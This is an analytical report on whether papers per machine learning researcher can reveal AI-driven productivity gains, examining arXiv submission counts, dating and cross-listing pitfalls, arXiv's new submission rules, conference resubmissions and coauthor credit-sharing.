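# Papers and Output per Machine Learning Researcher as a Sign of AI-Driven Productivity

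## What output per researcher could show about AI and research

Output per researcher is the number of papers, code releases or patents produced in a period, divided by the number of people who produced them. The measure has drawn new interest in machine learning, which builds programs that learn from data, because the field makes tools that might change its researchers' output. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can draft prose and code, now help machine learning researchers read, program and write. If that help makes them more productive, the average researcher should produce more papers and code, and anyone could look for the rise in public databases.

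### How a result becomes public

A machine learning result usually appears in public more than once. The authors post a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review (checking by other researchers), mostly on the server arXiv. arXiv dates from 1991 and, according to CERN Courier (2026), has long been the main channel for circulating papers before review in physics, mathematics, computer science and other quantitative fields. Around the same time, the authors submit the work to a conference such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting it. Accepted papers go into the proceedings and later into indexes such as DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications. Many authors also release their code, and a company may apply for a patent on the method.

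A tally that combines several sources can therefore count the same idea more than once. To avoid this, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts each source separately. It dates arXiv papers by their first version, includes all ICLR submissions, accepted or not, and excludes preprints from the DBLP count.

Even within arXiv, anyone counting machine learning papers has to decide which subject categories to include, and a paper can be in more than one. The server's *Category Taxonomy* assigns "all aspects of machine learning research" to cs.LG, and also allows cs.LG as the main category for papers that only apply machine learning methods. The cs.AI category excludes computer vision (cs.CV), language processing (cs.CL), robotics (cs.RO) and machine learning, and covers subjects such as planning, theorem proving and expert systems. Counting only cs.AI papers therefore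 misses much of the field, while adding up the totals for several categories counts some papers more than once. Li and colleagues sensibly pool eight AI-related categories and count each paper once, but the pool may still include papers such as a biologist's study that fits a neural network to protein data.

These counts are appealing because they are public, easy to compile and go back decades. Li and colleagues, for example, built a series for 2010 to 2025 from a metadata snapshot of 3.11 million arXiv records. Other measures require far more from the people being studied. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, including software that logs how researchers spend their hours and records of how a company divides its computing power. Companies hold most of that information and have commercial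 reasons to keep some of it private. Counts of papers per person are only an indirect signal, and a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), argues that the leading laboratories are best placed to monitor the automation of AI research and that outsiders relying on indirect signals would do so far less reliably.

### From saved time to progress

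The indicator relies on the assumptions that AI saves researchers time, that researchers use the saved time to produce more output, and that more output brings more progress. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

The evaluation organisation METR ran an experiment from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers completed tasks about 20% more slowly with AI tools than without them, according to METR (2026). The developers believed that the tools had sped them up, as *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the work, points out. Those tools are now old. METR began a second experiment with newer ones in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably lowers the estimated speedup, and METR considers the new data unreliable.

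Surveys partly fill the gap. In a May 2026 METR survey, respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x, but a gain of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered how much perception had differed from measurement before.

If AI does save researchers time, whether output rises depends on what else holds up the work. A researcher who gets the code for an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still wait a week for processors to run it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify results. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*,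 points out that AI helps less with laboratory work. Machine learning involves little of this, but limited computing power can delay research in much the same way.

How AI affects paper counts also depends on what researchers use it for. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Faster writing shortens the last stage before a paper goes public, so it could raise the number of papers by more than it raises the amount of research. But a researcher may instead spend the saved hours on extra experiments for a paper already under way, which would improve the work without raising the count.

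The step from output to progress is the weakest of all, partly because a paper count doesn't measure quality. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 166 complete papers on 67 AI topics. In structured reviews of 140 of them, the average score was 3.17 on a scale modelled on ICLR's, and only 11.4% of the papers averaged six or higher. Even if every paper is good, a field may progress less than its output suggests when many researchers work on the same topics. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers who used AI published about three times more papers but clustered around fewer topics.

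### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Productivity figures are less confusing when inputs, outputs and outcomes are kept separate. The inputs to research are people's working time and computing power. Outputs are what researchers release, such as papers and code. Outcomes are what the research is meant to achieve, which in machine learning means better methods and more capable models. Output per researcher divides an output by the number of researchers, so it leaves out computing power and outcomes.

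Output per researcher doesn't account for computing power, so it can rise without any contribution from AI tools. If a laboratory doubles the number of processors available to each researcher, its staff can run more experiments and may publish more. Changes in staff size also make output harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shrink research teams, but they also note that human labour may grow more valuable while some tasks still need people, so that headcount stays high or even rises. A team that keeps its output constant with half the staff has doubled its output per person, which a count of papers alone would not show.

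Companies sometimes publish input figures that can be mistaken for measures of productivity. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, rightly objects that this measures running time, which is an input, and not discoveries or researcher productivity. Estimates from usage data have a similar limit. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed more than 207,000 sessions with its model Claude and put the potential gain from current technology at roughly twofold in computational fields. That is an estimate of what the tools could do for research and is not based on a count of finished research.

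Chan and colleagues suggest one way to measure outcomes directly: compute efficiency, the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a given test score takes half as much computing this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. This tracks progress much more closely than a paper count does, but it does not show whether a gain came from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, or whether the best achievable score has changed. It also applies to a company or the industry, and credit for it is hard to divide among individuals. Papers list their authors, which is a large part of why paper counts are still used.

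### What a positive sign would have to look like

A rise in papers per researcher is easy to find, but on its own it is weak evidence that AI tools have raised productivity. To point to AI tools, the rise must exceed the earlier trend, follow the spread of the tools in time, remain after adjusting for quality, and be larger among researchers who use the tools more.

Output per researcher can grow for reasons that long predate LLMs, so an analyst who ignores the earlier trend will mistake its continuation for an effect of AI. For example, if output per researcher had grown by 3% a year up to 2022, the same pace would raise it by 9.3% by 2025 with no help from AI (1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 ≈ 1.093). If measured output in 2025 were 15% above its 2022 level, the excess over the trend would be about 5% (1.15 ÷ 1.093 ≈ 1.05), a third of the total increase. The right baseline also depends on how the analyst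 shares credit among coauthors. Earlier studies that gave each coauthor only a share of a joint paper found individual publication rates nearly stable over long periods. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which follows a decade of papers in several disciplines, found that many established trends in language, methods and collaboration continued after 2022.

The date when output per researcher began to rise can help rule out explanations. ChatGPT, released in 2022, could have contributed to a rise that began in 2023 but not to one that began in 2019. Even for a rise that began in 2023, much else changed in machine learning at about the same time, including the flow of newcomers into the field. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of a study of 2.1 million preprint records that compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, since the design cannot fully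 separate the chatbot's effect from other changes. There is still some reason to expect a visible break in the trend. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes for arXiv that before AI there was an easily discernible practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent submissions, and that this limit is now "up for debate".

Quality adjustment gives more weight to papers that matter more, for instance by counting only highly cited ones, and it can change what output per researcher appears to show. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) relates signs of LLM use in US research grants to the papers that followed. For grants from the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, more LLM involvement was associated with more publications, but the association was much weaker for highly cited papers. For grants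 from the National Science Foundation, the study found no significant relationship. These results are early, covering one or two years after each award, and come from outside machine learning.

Finally, the gain should be larger among people who use AI tools more. If people who avoid the tools raise their output as much as people who rely on them, the cause probably lies elsewhere. But productive people may also take up new tools sooner, so a larger gain among users is weak evidence unless the other conditions also hold. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) identifies authors whose papers cite works that do not exist, a strong sign of unchecked LLM text. Between the years before 2023 and 2025, their output on arXiv grew 1.93 times relative to matched authors without such citations. This growth fits both the expected timing and the link to use, but few people would call it a gain in research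 productivity.

### Which tools the data could register

AI tools have changed so quickly that a dataset's end date matters almost as much as its size. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people used it and similar chatbots to draft and polish text, explain papers, and write pieces of code that they copied into their programs. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, spread from 2025 on. A coding agent is an LLM connected to a computer, so it can read and edit files, run programs, look at the errors and try again with little supervision.

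Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) in Codex's public repository, dated April 2025 to June 2026. It had AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes came to more than 24 hours of estimated work.

By late 2026 agents were also carrying out whole studies. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that raters who compared these studies blind with recent human preprints scored them higher on rigour and lower on novelty and significance.

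| Tools | In wide use | Where an effect could first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | From late 2022 | arXiv preprints from 2023; submissions to ICLR 2024, due in 2023 |
| Coding agents | From 2025 | arXiv preprints from 2025; submissions to ICLR 2026, due in 2025 |
| Agents that run whole studies | Late 2026 | Monthly arXiv totals for late 2026; yearly counts per author only after the year ends |

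Most of the careful evidence is about chatbots. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), by Kusumegi and colleagues, tracks authors from January 2022 to July 2024, before coding agents came into general use. Li and colleagues' arXiv data run to the end of 2025, but their ICLR data stop at the 2025 conference, which took submissions in 2024, and their main DBLP comparison stops at 2023 because the index takes time to fill. Respondents to METR's survey put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times the level without it in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. These figures are recollections and impressions, but if they are even roughly right, most of the gain came after the per-author data ended or in their last few months.

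Data for late 2026 will be harder to interpret because on October 1 arXiv tightened its limit on how many papers one person may submit. The most prolific submitters can no longer post as much as they produce, although the server still received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

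## Counting the papers

Measuring output per researcher requires a count of papers, and several counts are defensible. For roughly the same two years, 2024 to 2026, analysts have reported machine learning papers growing by 18% a year, artificial intelligence papers growing more than sixfold, and arXiv as a whole doubling. These figures differ mostly because the analysts counted different papers, dated them differently, and covered different months.

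### arXiv's monthly totals

The most quoted series is arXiv's own count of new papers per month. Boboris gives counts of 9,869 for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions therefore grew at a compound rate of nearly 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and 40% a year from 2024 to 2026. Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026.

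The arithmetic is right, but the 40% depends on just two months. September 2024 had 21 weekdays and September 2026 had 22. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London who used an AI agent to analyze arXiv's records, estimates that a month with 1% more weekdays gets about 0.87% more submissions. Adjusting for the extra weekday lowers the 40% to about 37%.

The choice of month matters more, because growth sped up during 2026. Contaldi compares totals for January to September and finds growth of 16.6% in 2025 and 30.0% in 2026, which averages about 23% a year. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compare January to August and find 26.8% for 2026. Together these figures imply about 26,600 submissions in September 2025, so September totals grew by roughly 29% in one year and 52% in the next, which averages about 40% a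 year.

arXiv's cumulative count of submissions appears to leave out papers that moderators rejected, so stricter moderation would lower it even if people wrote just as much. arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions*, lists 2,980,812 submissions as of March 12, 2026. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv took over from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available on the server.

The larger problem for this indicator is that arXiv's total covers every field. Contaldi separates papers that carry a computer science label from those that don't. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the computer science papers grew by 24.2% a year and the rest by 8.1%, close to arXiv's long-run rate, so computer science accounts for the faster growth of those years. But from December 2025 to September 2026, papers outside computer science ran 17.1% above their earlier trend, compared with 5.5%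 for computer science. Mathematics papers without a computer science label rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Much of arXiv's 2026 surge therefore comes from mathematicians rather than machine learning researchers.

Boboris also writes, without giving a figure, that repositories everywhere are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, which is close to the quantity of interest. Contaldi found that the average author in mathematics appeared on 1.11 papers in September 2025 and 1.27 a year later, although about two-thirds of the growth in papers came from an increase in the number of authors.

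### Machine learning's growth rate and the dating error

The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) compared growth rates of working papers in several fields, which allows for each field's earlier trend. New machine learning papers grew by 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, although he would have expected the biggest jump in that field. Growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics. Output per person in machine learning may still have changed, since the number of authors was changing too, but the steady growth rules out the surge in papers that many people expected by then.

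Goldsmith-Pinkham also warns about an error that can make such a flood appear when output is flat. arXiv records the dates of a paper's first and latest versions, and it is easy to sort papers by the latest date by accident. Suppose authors post 100 new papers every month and revise half of them once, six months later. Sorted by latest version, an older month has 100 papers, 50 that were never revised and 50 earlier ones that were revised that month. Each of the last six months has 150, because all 100 of its new papers are still unrevised and 50 earlier ones were revised that month. The chart therefore shows a 50% surge in the last six months, and a chart redrawn half a year later would show the same surge moved forward six months.

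Woit (2026), in the blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…*, first counted papers by the date of their latest version, then corrected the count. He searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,137 for January 2026 against 659 a year earlier, a rise of 73%. A commenter pointed out the error. By original submission date, the numbers were 617 and 544, a rise of 13%. The apparent 53% increase for December shrank to 5%. Another commenter simulated submissions and revisions and got the same spurious surge in the most recent months.

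Counting papers by arXiv identifier causes a smaller distortion. Identifiers begin with the year and month in which arXiv announces a paper, which can be later than the month of submission, as its help page *Availability of submissions* explains. This hardly affects yearly totals, but it could matter for single months in 2026, because moderators were holding some papers for days or weeks, according to a statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. The date of a paper's first version is the safest to use, and Li and colleagues used it for their series.

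### Why cs.AI and cs.LG disagree

When arXiv announced its cap on submissions, it singled out cs.AI, where submissions had grown more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026) and 闻乐 (2026). 闻乐, who writes for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that other categories had roughly doubled. Gault (2026), in the news outlet 404 Media, attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole, but that can't be right, because Contaldi's growth rates for computer science, 23.9% in 2025 and 33.0% in 2026, compound to about 65%.

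Even for cs.AI, the sixfold figure holds only under a narrow definition. Every arXiv paper has one primary category and can be cross-listed in others. Contaldi counts a paper in every category where it appears, and by that count cs.AI grew by 40.5% in 2025 and 42.7% in 2026, so it doubled over the two years. The most likely explanation is that arXiv counted only papers with cs.AI as their primary category. If so, at most about 1,000 papers had cs.AI as their primary category in September 2024, which is a sixth of the 6,008 papers listed there, as primary or cross-listed, in September 2026. Around 3,000 papers were listed there in September 2024, so many of them would have had cs.LG, cs.CL or another category as primary.

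On this reading, part of the sixfold rise comes from authors choosing cs.AI for papers they would once have put in cs.LG or cs.CL. A paper about an LLM that plans and uses tools could reasonably go in any of the three, so cs.AI can grow without anyone writing more papers. Growth is still fast when cross-lists are counted, but cs.AI had been growing at about 47% a year since 2022, and Contaldi finds no acceleration there in 2026.

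Whether growth in cs.LG papers has accelerated depends on where the data end. Goldsmith-Pinkham's analysis was out by June 2026, while Contaldi's counts run to September. The two agree on the earlier period, with Contaldi's trend for cs.LG at 17.7% a year from January 2022 to November 2025. Comparing January–September of each year, Contaldi finds growth of 20.0% in 2025 and 25.3% in 2026.

He also searched each category for a month in which its growth rate changed, using the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. For cs.LG, adding a break improved the score by 8, compared with 123 for mathematics, and any month from December 2025 to June 2026 fitted about equally well. Growth in cs.LG has therefore probably begun to speed up, but modestly and too recently for Goldsmith-Pinkham's data to include much of the change.

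| What the analyst counted | Comparison | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv (Boboris) | September 2024 to September 2026 | 40% |
| All of arXiv (Contaldi) | January–September, 2024 to 2026 | 23% |
| cs.LG (Goldsmith-Pinkham) | 2024 to 2026, published by June | 18% |
| cs.LG with cross-lists (Contaldi) | January–September, 2024 to 2026 | 23% |
| cs.AI with cross-lists (Contaldi) | January–September, 2024 to 2026 | 42% |
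| cs.AI, arXiv's own figure (Avasthi) | 2024 to 2026 | over 140% |

Adding categories together could count many papers more than once. In September 2026, 6,008 papers carried the cs.AI label, 5,730 carried cs.LG and 2,880 carried cs.CL. These sum to 14,618, but there could be as few as 6,008 different papers.

How cross-listed papers are counted can even reverse a trend. Nee and colleagues count every entry in arXiv's electrical engineering archive and find an 8.6% fall in 2026. Contaldi leaves out papers that also carry a computer science label and finds a 25.3% rise. The extra month in his data can't explain a gap this wide, so most of it must come from the papers with both labels or from differences in how the two tools index them. For machine learning, the pooled count that Li and colleagues use avoids these problems, as long as the categories stay the same every year.

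### Conference submissions and published papers

Machine learning researchers send much of their best work to three large conferences (ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS)). Their submission totals are a convenient numerator for papers per researcher, since nearly all the papers are from the field. *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that ICLR had a record number of submissions in November 2026. Scholars called its rejections unfair, and the organisers said they had to cull some papers after an influx of poorly written, AI-generated work.

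A conference total counts submissions, though, and one paper can be submitted several times. Authors rejected by one of the three conferences can usually submit to another within months. If each conference accepts a quarter of its submissions and authors submit a paper up to three times, 100 new papers produce 100 submissions at the first attempt, 75 at the second and 56 at the third, or 231 in all.

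Resubmission also distorts the growth in submissions, which matters more here than their number. If conferences had accepted 30% instead of 25%, the same 100 papers would have produced 219 submissions. A drop in the acceptance rate from 30% to 25% therefore raises submissions by about 6% without any new research. Submissions also rise when authors are more persistent, or when a conference rejects papers early and their authors can send them elsewhere sooner. An analyst can limit the problem by matching titles and abstracts across conferences and years and counting each paper once. This is rarely a problem on arXiv, because a paper keeps its first date however many conferences reject it.

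Counting only accepted papers avoids most resubmissions, but the count reflects venues' capacity as much as researchers' output. Goldsmith-Pinkham prefers working papers because journals will probably keep their number of slots fixed in the short run, so a surge in writing would barely change how many papers they publish. Conferences can expand faster, but they also decide how many papers to accept.

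The American Economic Review received fewer submissions in 2025 than at its 2018 peak, and Goldsmith-Pinkham suspects that a fee increase from $200 to $300 for non-members may have contributed. Preprints are the best of these sources for machine learning, as long as the analyst accounts for changes in arXiv's rules.

### How arXiv's rules bend the series

Since October 2025 arXiv has tightened its rules several times. The October change, which applied only to computer science, requires proof that a journal or conference has accepted a review article (a survey of existing work) or a position paper (an argument for a view) after peer review. According to The Decoder, these were never among arXiv's officially accepted types of paper, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were unaffected.

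A rule like this lowers the count once and doesn't affect later growth, so any comparison that spans October 2025 understates growth. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found that reviews made up 15.8% of cs.AI papers in its sample, compared with 23.4% in software engineering and 49.2% in the category for computers and society. If the rule had removed every review from cs.AI, the 42.7% growth that Contaldi measured for 2026 would correspond to 69% among all other papers. The true figure is between the two, because the rule still allows reviews that pass peer review.

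This weakens one of Contaldi's conclusions. He finds that cs.AI has run slightly below its trend since December 2025, and he takes the lack of a surge in the AI categories as a sign that the 2026 increase is happening elsewhere. But the rule took effect just before his comparison period began, and he doesn't adjust for it. The rule can't explain everything, since cs.CL papers ran 21% below a trend that had started to flatten in 2024, but it could be hiding some acceleration in cs.AI.

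An analyst could roughly correct for surveys by removing papers with survey-like titles from every year and comparing the remaining counts. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) identified surveys by title words such as "survey", "review", "overview" and "taxonomy", and found 10,063 of them in computer science from 2020 to 2024. This filter would miss position papers and remove a few papers that aren't surveys.

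Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to have an endorsement from an established author, and an academic email address is no longer enough. This mostly holds back newcomers, so it affects the number of people as well as the number of papers. Gault reports that in May arXiv announced year-long bans for researchers who submit careless AI-generated work. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted in CERN Courier. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and instructions that the model left in the text. Such cases are probably too few to change the totals directly, but the threat of a ban may make some authors more cautious.

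The cap of October 1, 2026 limits each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month across all fields combined. A limit from 2024 also allows no more than three active submissions at once. A rejected paper counts toward the monthly two, but a paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it does not. 闻乐 adds that arXiv plans no exemption for conference deadlines, and advises submitters to plan ahead. Some papers may therefore appear a month or two later, which would flatten the usual peaks around deadlines.

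The cap applies only to the person who uploads the paper, so a group of five could still post ten papers a month by taking turns. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to do this. One person uploading alone can still post 24 papers a year. telescoper was unsure whether revised versions count towards the limit, but this doesn't affect a series that dates papers by their first version.

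The total kept rising in October despite the cap, to 52% above the 27,692 of October 2025, although October 2026 had the same number of weekdays as September. Contaldi partly explains this with figures from mathematics. The cap can only have displaced a paper if at least one of its authors was on three or more papers that month, which was true of 23.5% of mathematics papers in September. Only 53 of 13,536 mathematics authors were on more than five. He has no equivalent figures for machine learning, where large teams and senior authors with many coauthors are common, so the share of papers that the cap could have displaced may well be higher. Outsiders cannot observe the effect directly because arXiv's public records do not identify the account that submitted each paper.

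## Counting the researchers and sharing the credit

Most machine learning papers have several authors, so anyone measuring papers per researcher has to decide how much of each paper to credit to each author. Depending on that decision, computer scientists' output since 2010 has risen by half or fallen by about a seventh.

### Three ways to credit a paper

Suppose four researchers write three papers in a year. Ana writes one alone. Ben and Ana write another, with Ben listed first. Chen, Ben, Ana and Dana write the third, with Chen listed first.

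Whole counting gives every coauthor full credit for the paper. Fractional counting gives each of n coauthors 1/n of the paper, so a researcher with one solo paper, one two-author paper and one four-author paper earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. First-author counting gives the whole paper to the author listed first.

| | Whole | Fractional | First-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
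| Chen | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Dana | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total credit | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean per credited author | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under whole counting the credits add up to seven for only three papers. Under the other two rules they add up to three, so two identities hold for any set of papers:

- papers = authors × mean fractional output (here 3 = 4 × 0.75)
- mean fractional output = mean whole-count output ÷ mean team size (here 0.75 = 1.75 ÷ 2.33, since seven author names on three papers make an average team of 2.33)

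Suppose the four agree to put all their names on every paper. Each then has three papers by whole counting, so the mean rises 71%, from 1.75 to 3. Mean fractional output stays at 0.75, because the group still has only three papers. Whole counts are therefore a poor guide to productivity when teams are growing.

Counting only first authors also resists this kind of inflation, but it gives no credit to a supervisor who guides ten projects. It doesn't work when authors list themselves alphabetically, as many mathematicians do.

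### Individual output before LLMs

The best long-run baseline suggests that fractional output should not rise. *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) followed 41,427 researchers from all disciplines who published their first paper between 1900 and 1998, and counted what each published in the first fifteen years. Whole counts rose in most disciplines after 1980, but the number of coauthors rose faster. Fractional output, calculated as each person's papers divided by their average number of coauthors, fell over the century as a whole and, after 1980, held steady or fell in most disciplines. Researchers who started in 1998 were also first author on about two fewer papers than those who started in 1950.

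Fanelli and Larivière's sample leaves out anyone who stopped publishing within fifteen years and anyone outside North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, so it covers only long careers in rich countries. They also point out that any fractional count falls if a field starts naming people it used to leave off papers, such as technicians and laboratory heads, even if everyone works as before.

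Teams in computer science have grown too. In *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019), Blackburn, McKinley and Xie found that the number of authors at top conferences had grown 50% faster than the number of papers because authors collaborated more. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the mean number of authors per accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* found a similar trend in biology. Alumni of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory averaged 3.6 articles each in all three cohorts, but the later cohorts had fewer first-author articles, and the average number of authors per article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020.

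### Where the extra computer science papers came from

Li and colleagues applied the identities to computer science from 2010 to 2025. Their arXiv dataset has 852,481 papers by 787,999 distinct authors across the 40 computer science categories. They built the same series from 5.08 million journal and conference papers in DBLP and from submissions to ICLR 2017 through ICLR 2025. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and ORCID, a registry of researcher identifiers, to check whether people new to arXiv were also new to research.

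The number of papers equals the number of authors times the mean output per author. Li and colleagues took logarithms, so the log growth in papers equals the log growth in authors plus the log growth in mean output, and each term has a share of the total. If the number of authors doubles, authors contribute 100% of the growth when papers also double and 50% when papers quadruple. One term's share can exceed 100% when the other term falls.

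From 2022 to 2025, growth in the number of active authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in papers under fractional counting, and higher output per author accounted for 1.1%. Under first-author counting, the shares were 91.1% and 8.9%. The small gain in output per author under first-author counting is the only hint in these totals that individual productivity rose as chatbots spread.

Over the longer run, the choice of counting rule decides the sign of the change:

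| arXiv computer science | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per author, whole counting | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80% |
| Papers per author, fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

The eight AI-related categories showed the same pattern: whole counts rose 69.5%, average team size rose 87.2% and fractional output fell 9.5%. ICLR received 23.9 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2017, from 25.0 times as many authors.

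Many established researchers began posting their work on arXiv, so not all of the growth in its authors comes from people joining the field. The number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while the number in DBLP only doubled. Over those years the share of active DBLP authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points. About three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published somewhere else.

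Defining an active author as someone with at least one paper in the year can also hide productivity gains. Suppose 1,000 researchers each publish one solo paper every second year, so 500 of them are active in any given year. If AI tools let all of them publish every year, the field goes from 500 papers and 500 active authors to 1,000 of each. Output per active author stays at one, so the decomposition attributes the entire gain to author growth, although nobody joined the field and everyone published twice as often. AI tools may therefore have contributed more than 1.1% of the growth, even though the decomposition attributes 98.9% to author growth. Counting authors over windows of two or three years would reduce the error.

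### How the mean stayed near 0.50

Mean fractional output hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, but researchers who published in both years produced much more in 2025. Li and colleagues sorted everyone active in either year into four groups. The paper totals below are the number of authors multiplied by the mean.

| Group | Authors | Mean output 2021 | Mean output 2025 | Papers 2021 | Papers 2025 |
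|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing authors | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | 47,600 | 67,300 |
| Active in 2021, not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | 29,900 | – |
| First paper after 2021, active in 2025 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | – | 66,900 |
| Returned after no paper in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | – | 18,000 |
| All active authors | 155,620, then 308,583 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 77,500 | 152,200 |

Continuing authors raised their output by 41%, from 0.699 to 0.988 papers a year. But their share of all authors fell from 44% in 2021 to 22% in 2025, because the total number of authors almost doubled. Authors who entered after 2021 made up 66% of the 2025 total and averaged 0.328 papers, while the remaining 12% averaged 0.493. The overall mean in 2025 was therefore about 0.49, almost exactly the same as in 2021.

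About 74,700 more papers appeared in 2025 than in 2021. Continuing authors accounted for about 19,700 of these, or 26%, by producing more than before. The other 74% is the output of new and returning authors minus that of authors who had dropped out. The overall mean alone would not show the increase among continuing authors.

### How much of the 41% is new

Ordinary career progression could produce a 41% rise among the same people over four years, although a new technology may explain the rise for some of them. In a hypothetical field of 300 researchers, 100 juniors each write 0.4 papers a year and 200 seniors each write 1.0. Over four years, the juniors become seniors, 100 of the original seniors retire, and 100 new juniors arrive. The field's mean is 0.8 at both the start and the end. The average for the 200 people present throughout rises 43%, from 0.7 to 1.0, although nobody writes more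 than their predecessors did at the same career stage.

Real data come close to this. Everyone who continued from 2021 to 2025 had at least four years of history on arXiv by the end, and many were newcomers at the start. Posting habits could add to the rise, since a researcher who wrote the same number of papers in both years, but put half of them on arXiv in 2021 and all of them in 2025, would seem to have doubled their output.

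In one result, Li and colleagues roughly control for career stage by looking at authors at least four years past their first arXiv paper. The share of these authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper rose from 19.9% in 2021 to 27.3% in 2025. Most authors with so little credit have a single paper with five or more names on it, so larger teams explain much of the increase. Still, a general gain in productivity among experienced researchers should have reduced that share.

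Average output appears to rise more when the group being averaged can change from year to year. Li and colleagues followed the top 5% of authors by output in 2018–2020. Counting only first-author papers, the mean for members active in each year rose by nearly half from 2021 to 2025, compared with about a third for members who published as first author in both years. The increases differ because members who are publishing less are more likely to have no paper in a given year and so drop out of the average.

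Running the same comparison on earlier periods, such as 2013 to 2017 and 2017 to 2021, would show how much continuing authors' output rose before chatbots could have helped. Li and colleagues report earlier four-year windows for inequality but not for the mean of continuing authors. The earlier rises were probably substantial, judging by their other figures. Between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, the number of active authors grew about 2.3-fold every four years, faster than the doubling from 2021 to 2025, while mean fractional output fell by only about 6% every four years. If newcomers then published much less than established authors, as they do now, established authors must have raised their output considerably to keep the mean that steady. This is only an inference, because newcomers may have been closer to the average when teams were smaller. Until someone runs the earlier comparisons, the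 41% is an upper limit on the part of the rise that needs a new explanation, and the real figure may be far smaller.

### The most productive authors

The gains that did occur went mostly to a minority of authors. Among continuing authors in the top 5% by earlier first-author output, the mean rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year. The author at the ninetieth percentile raised output by two-thirds. Under fractional counting, the mean also rose by about a third, and the median rose by less than a tenth. About 56% of the group increased their output and 43% reduced it.

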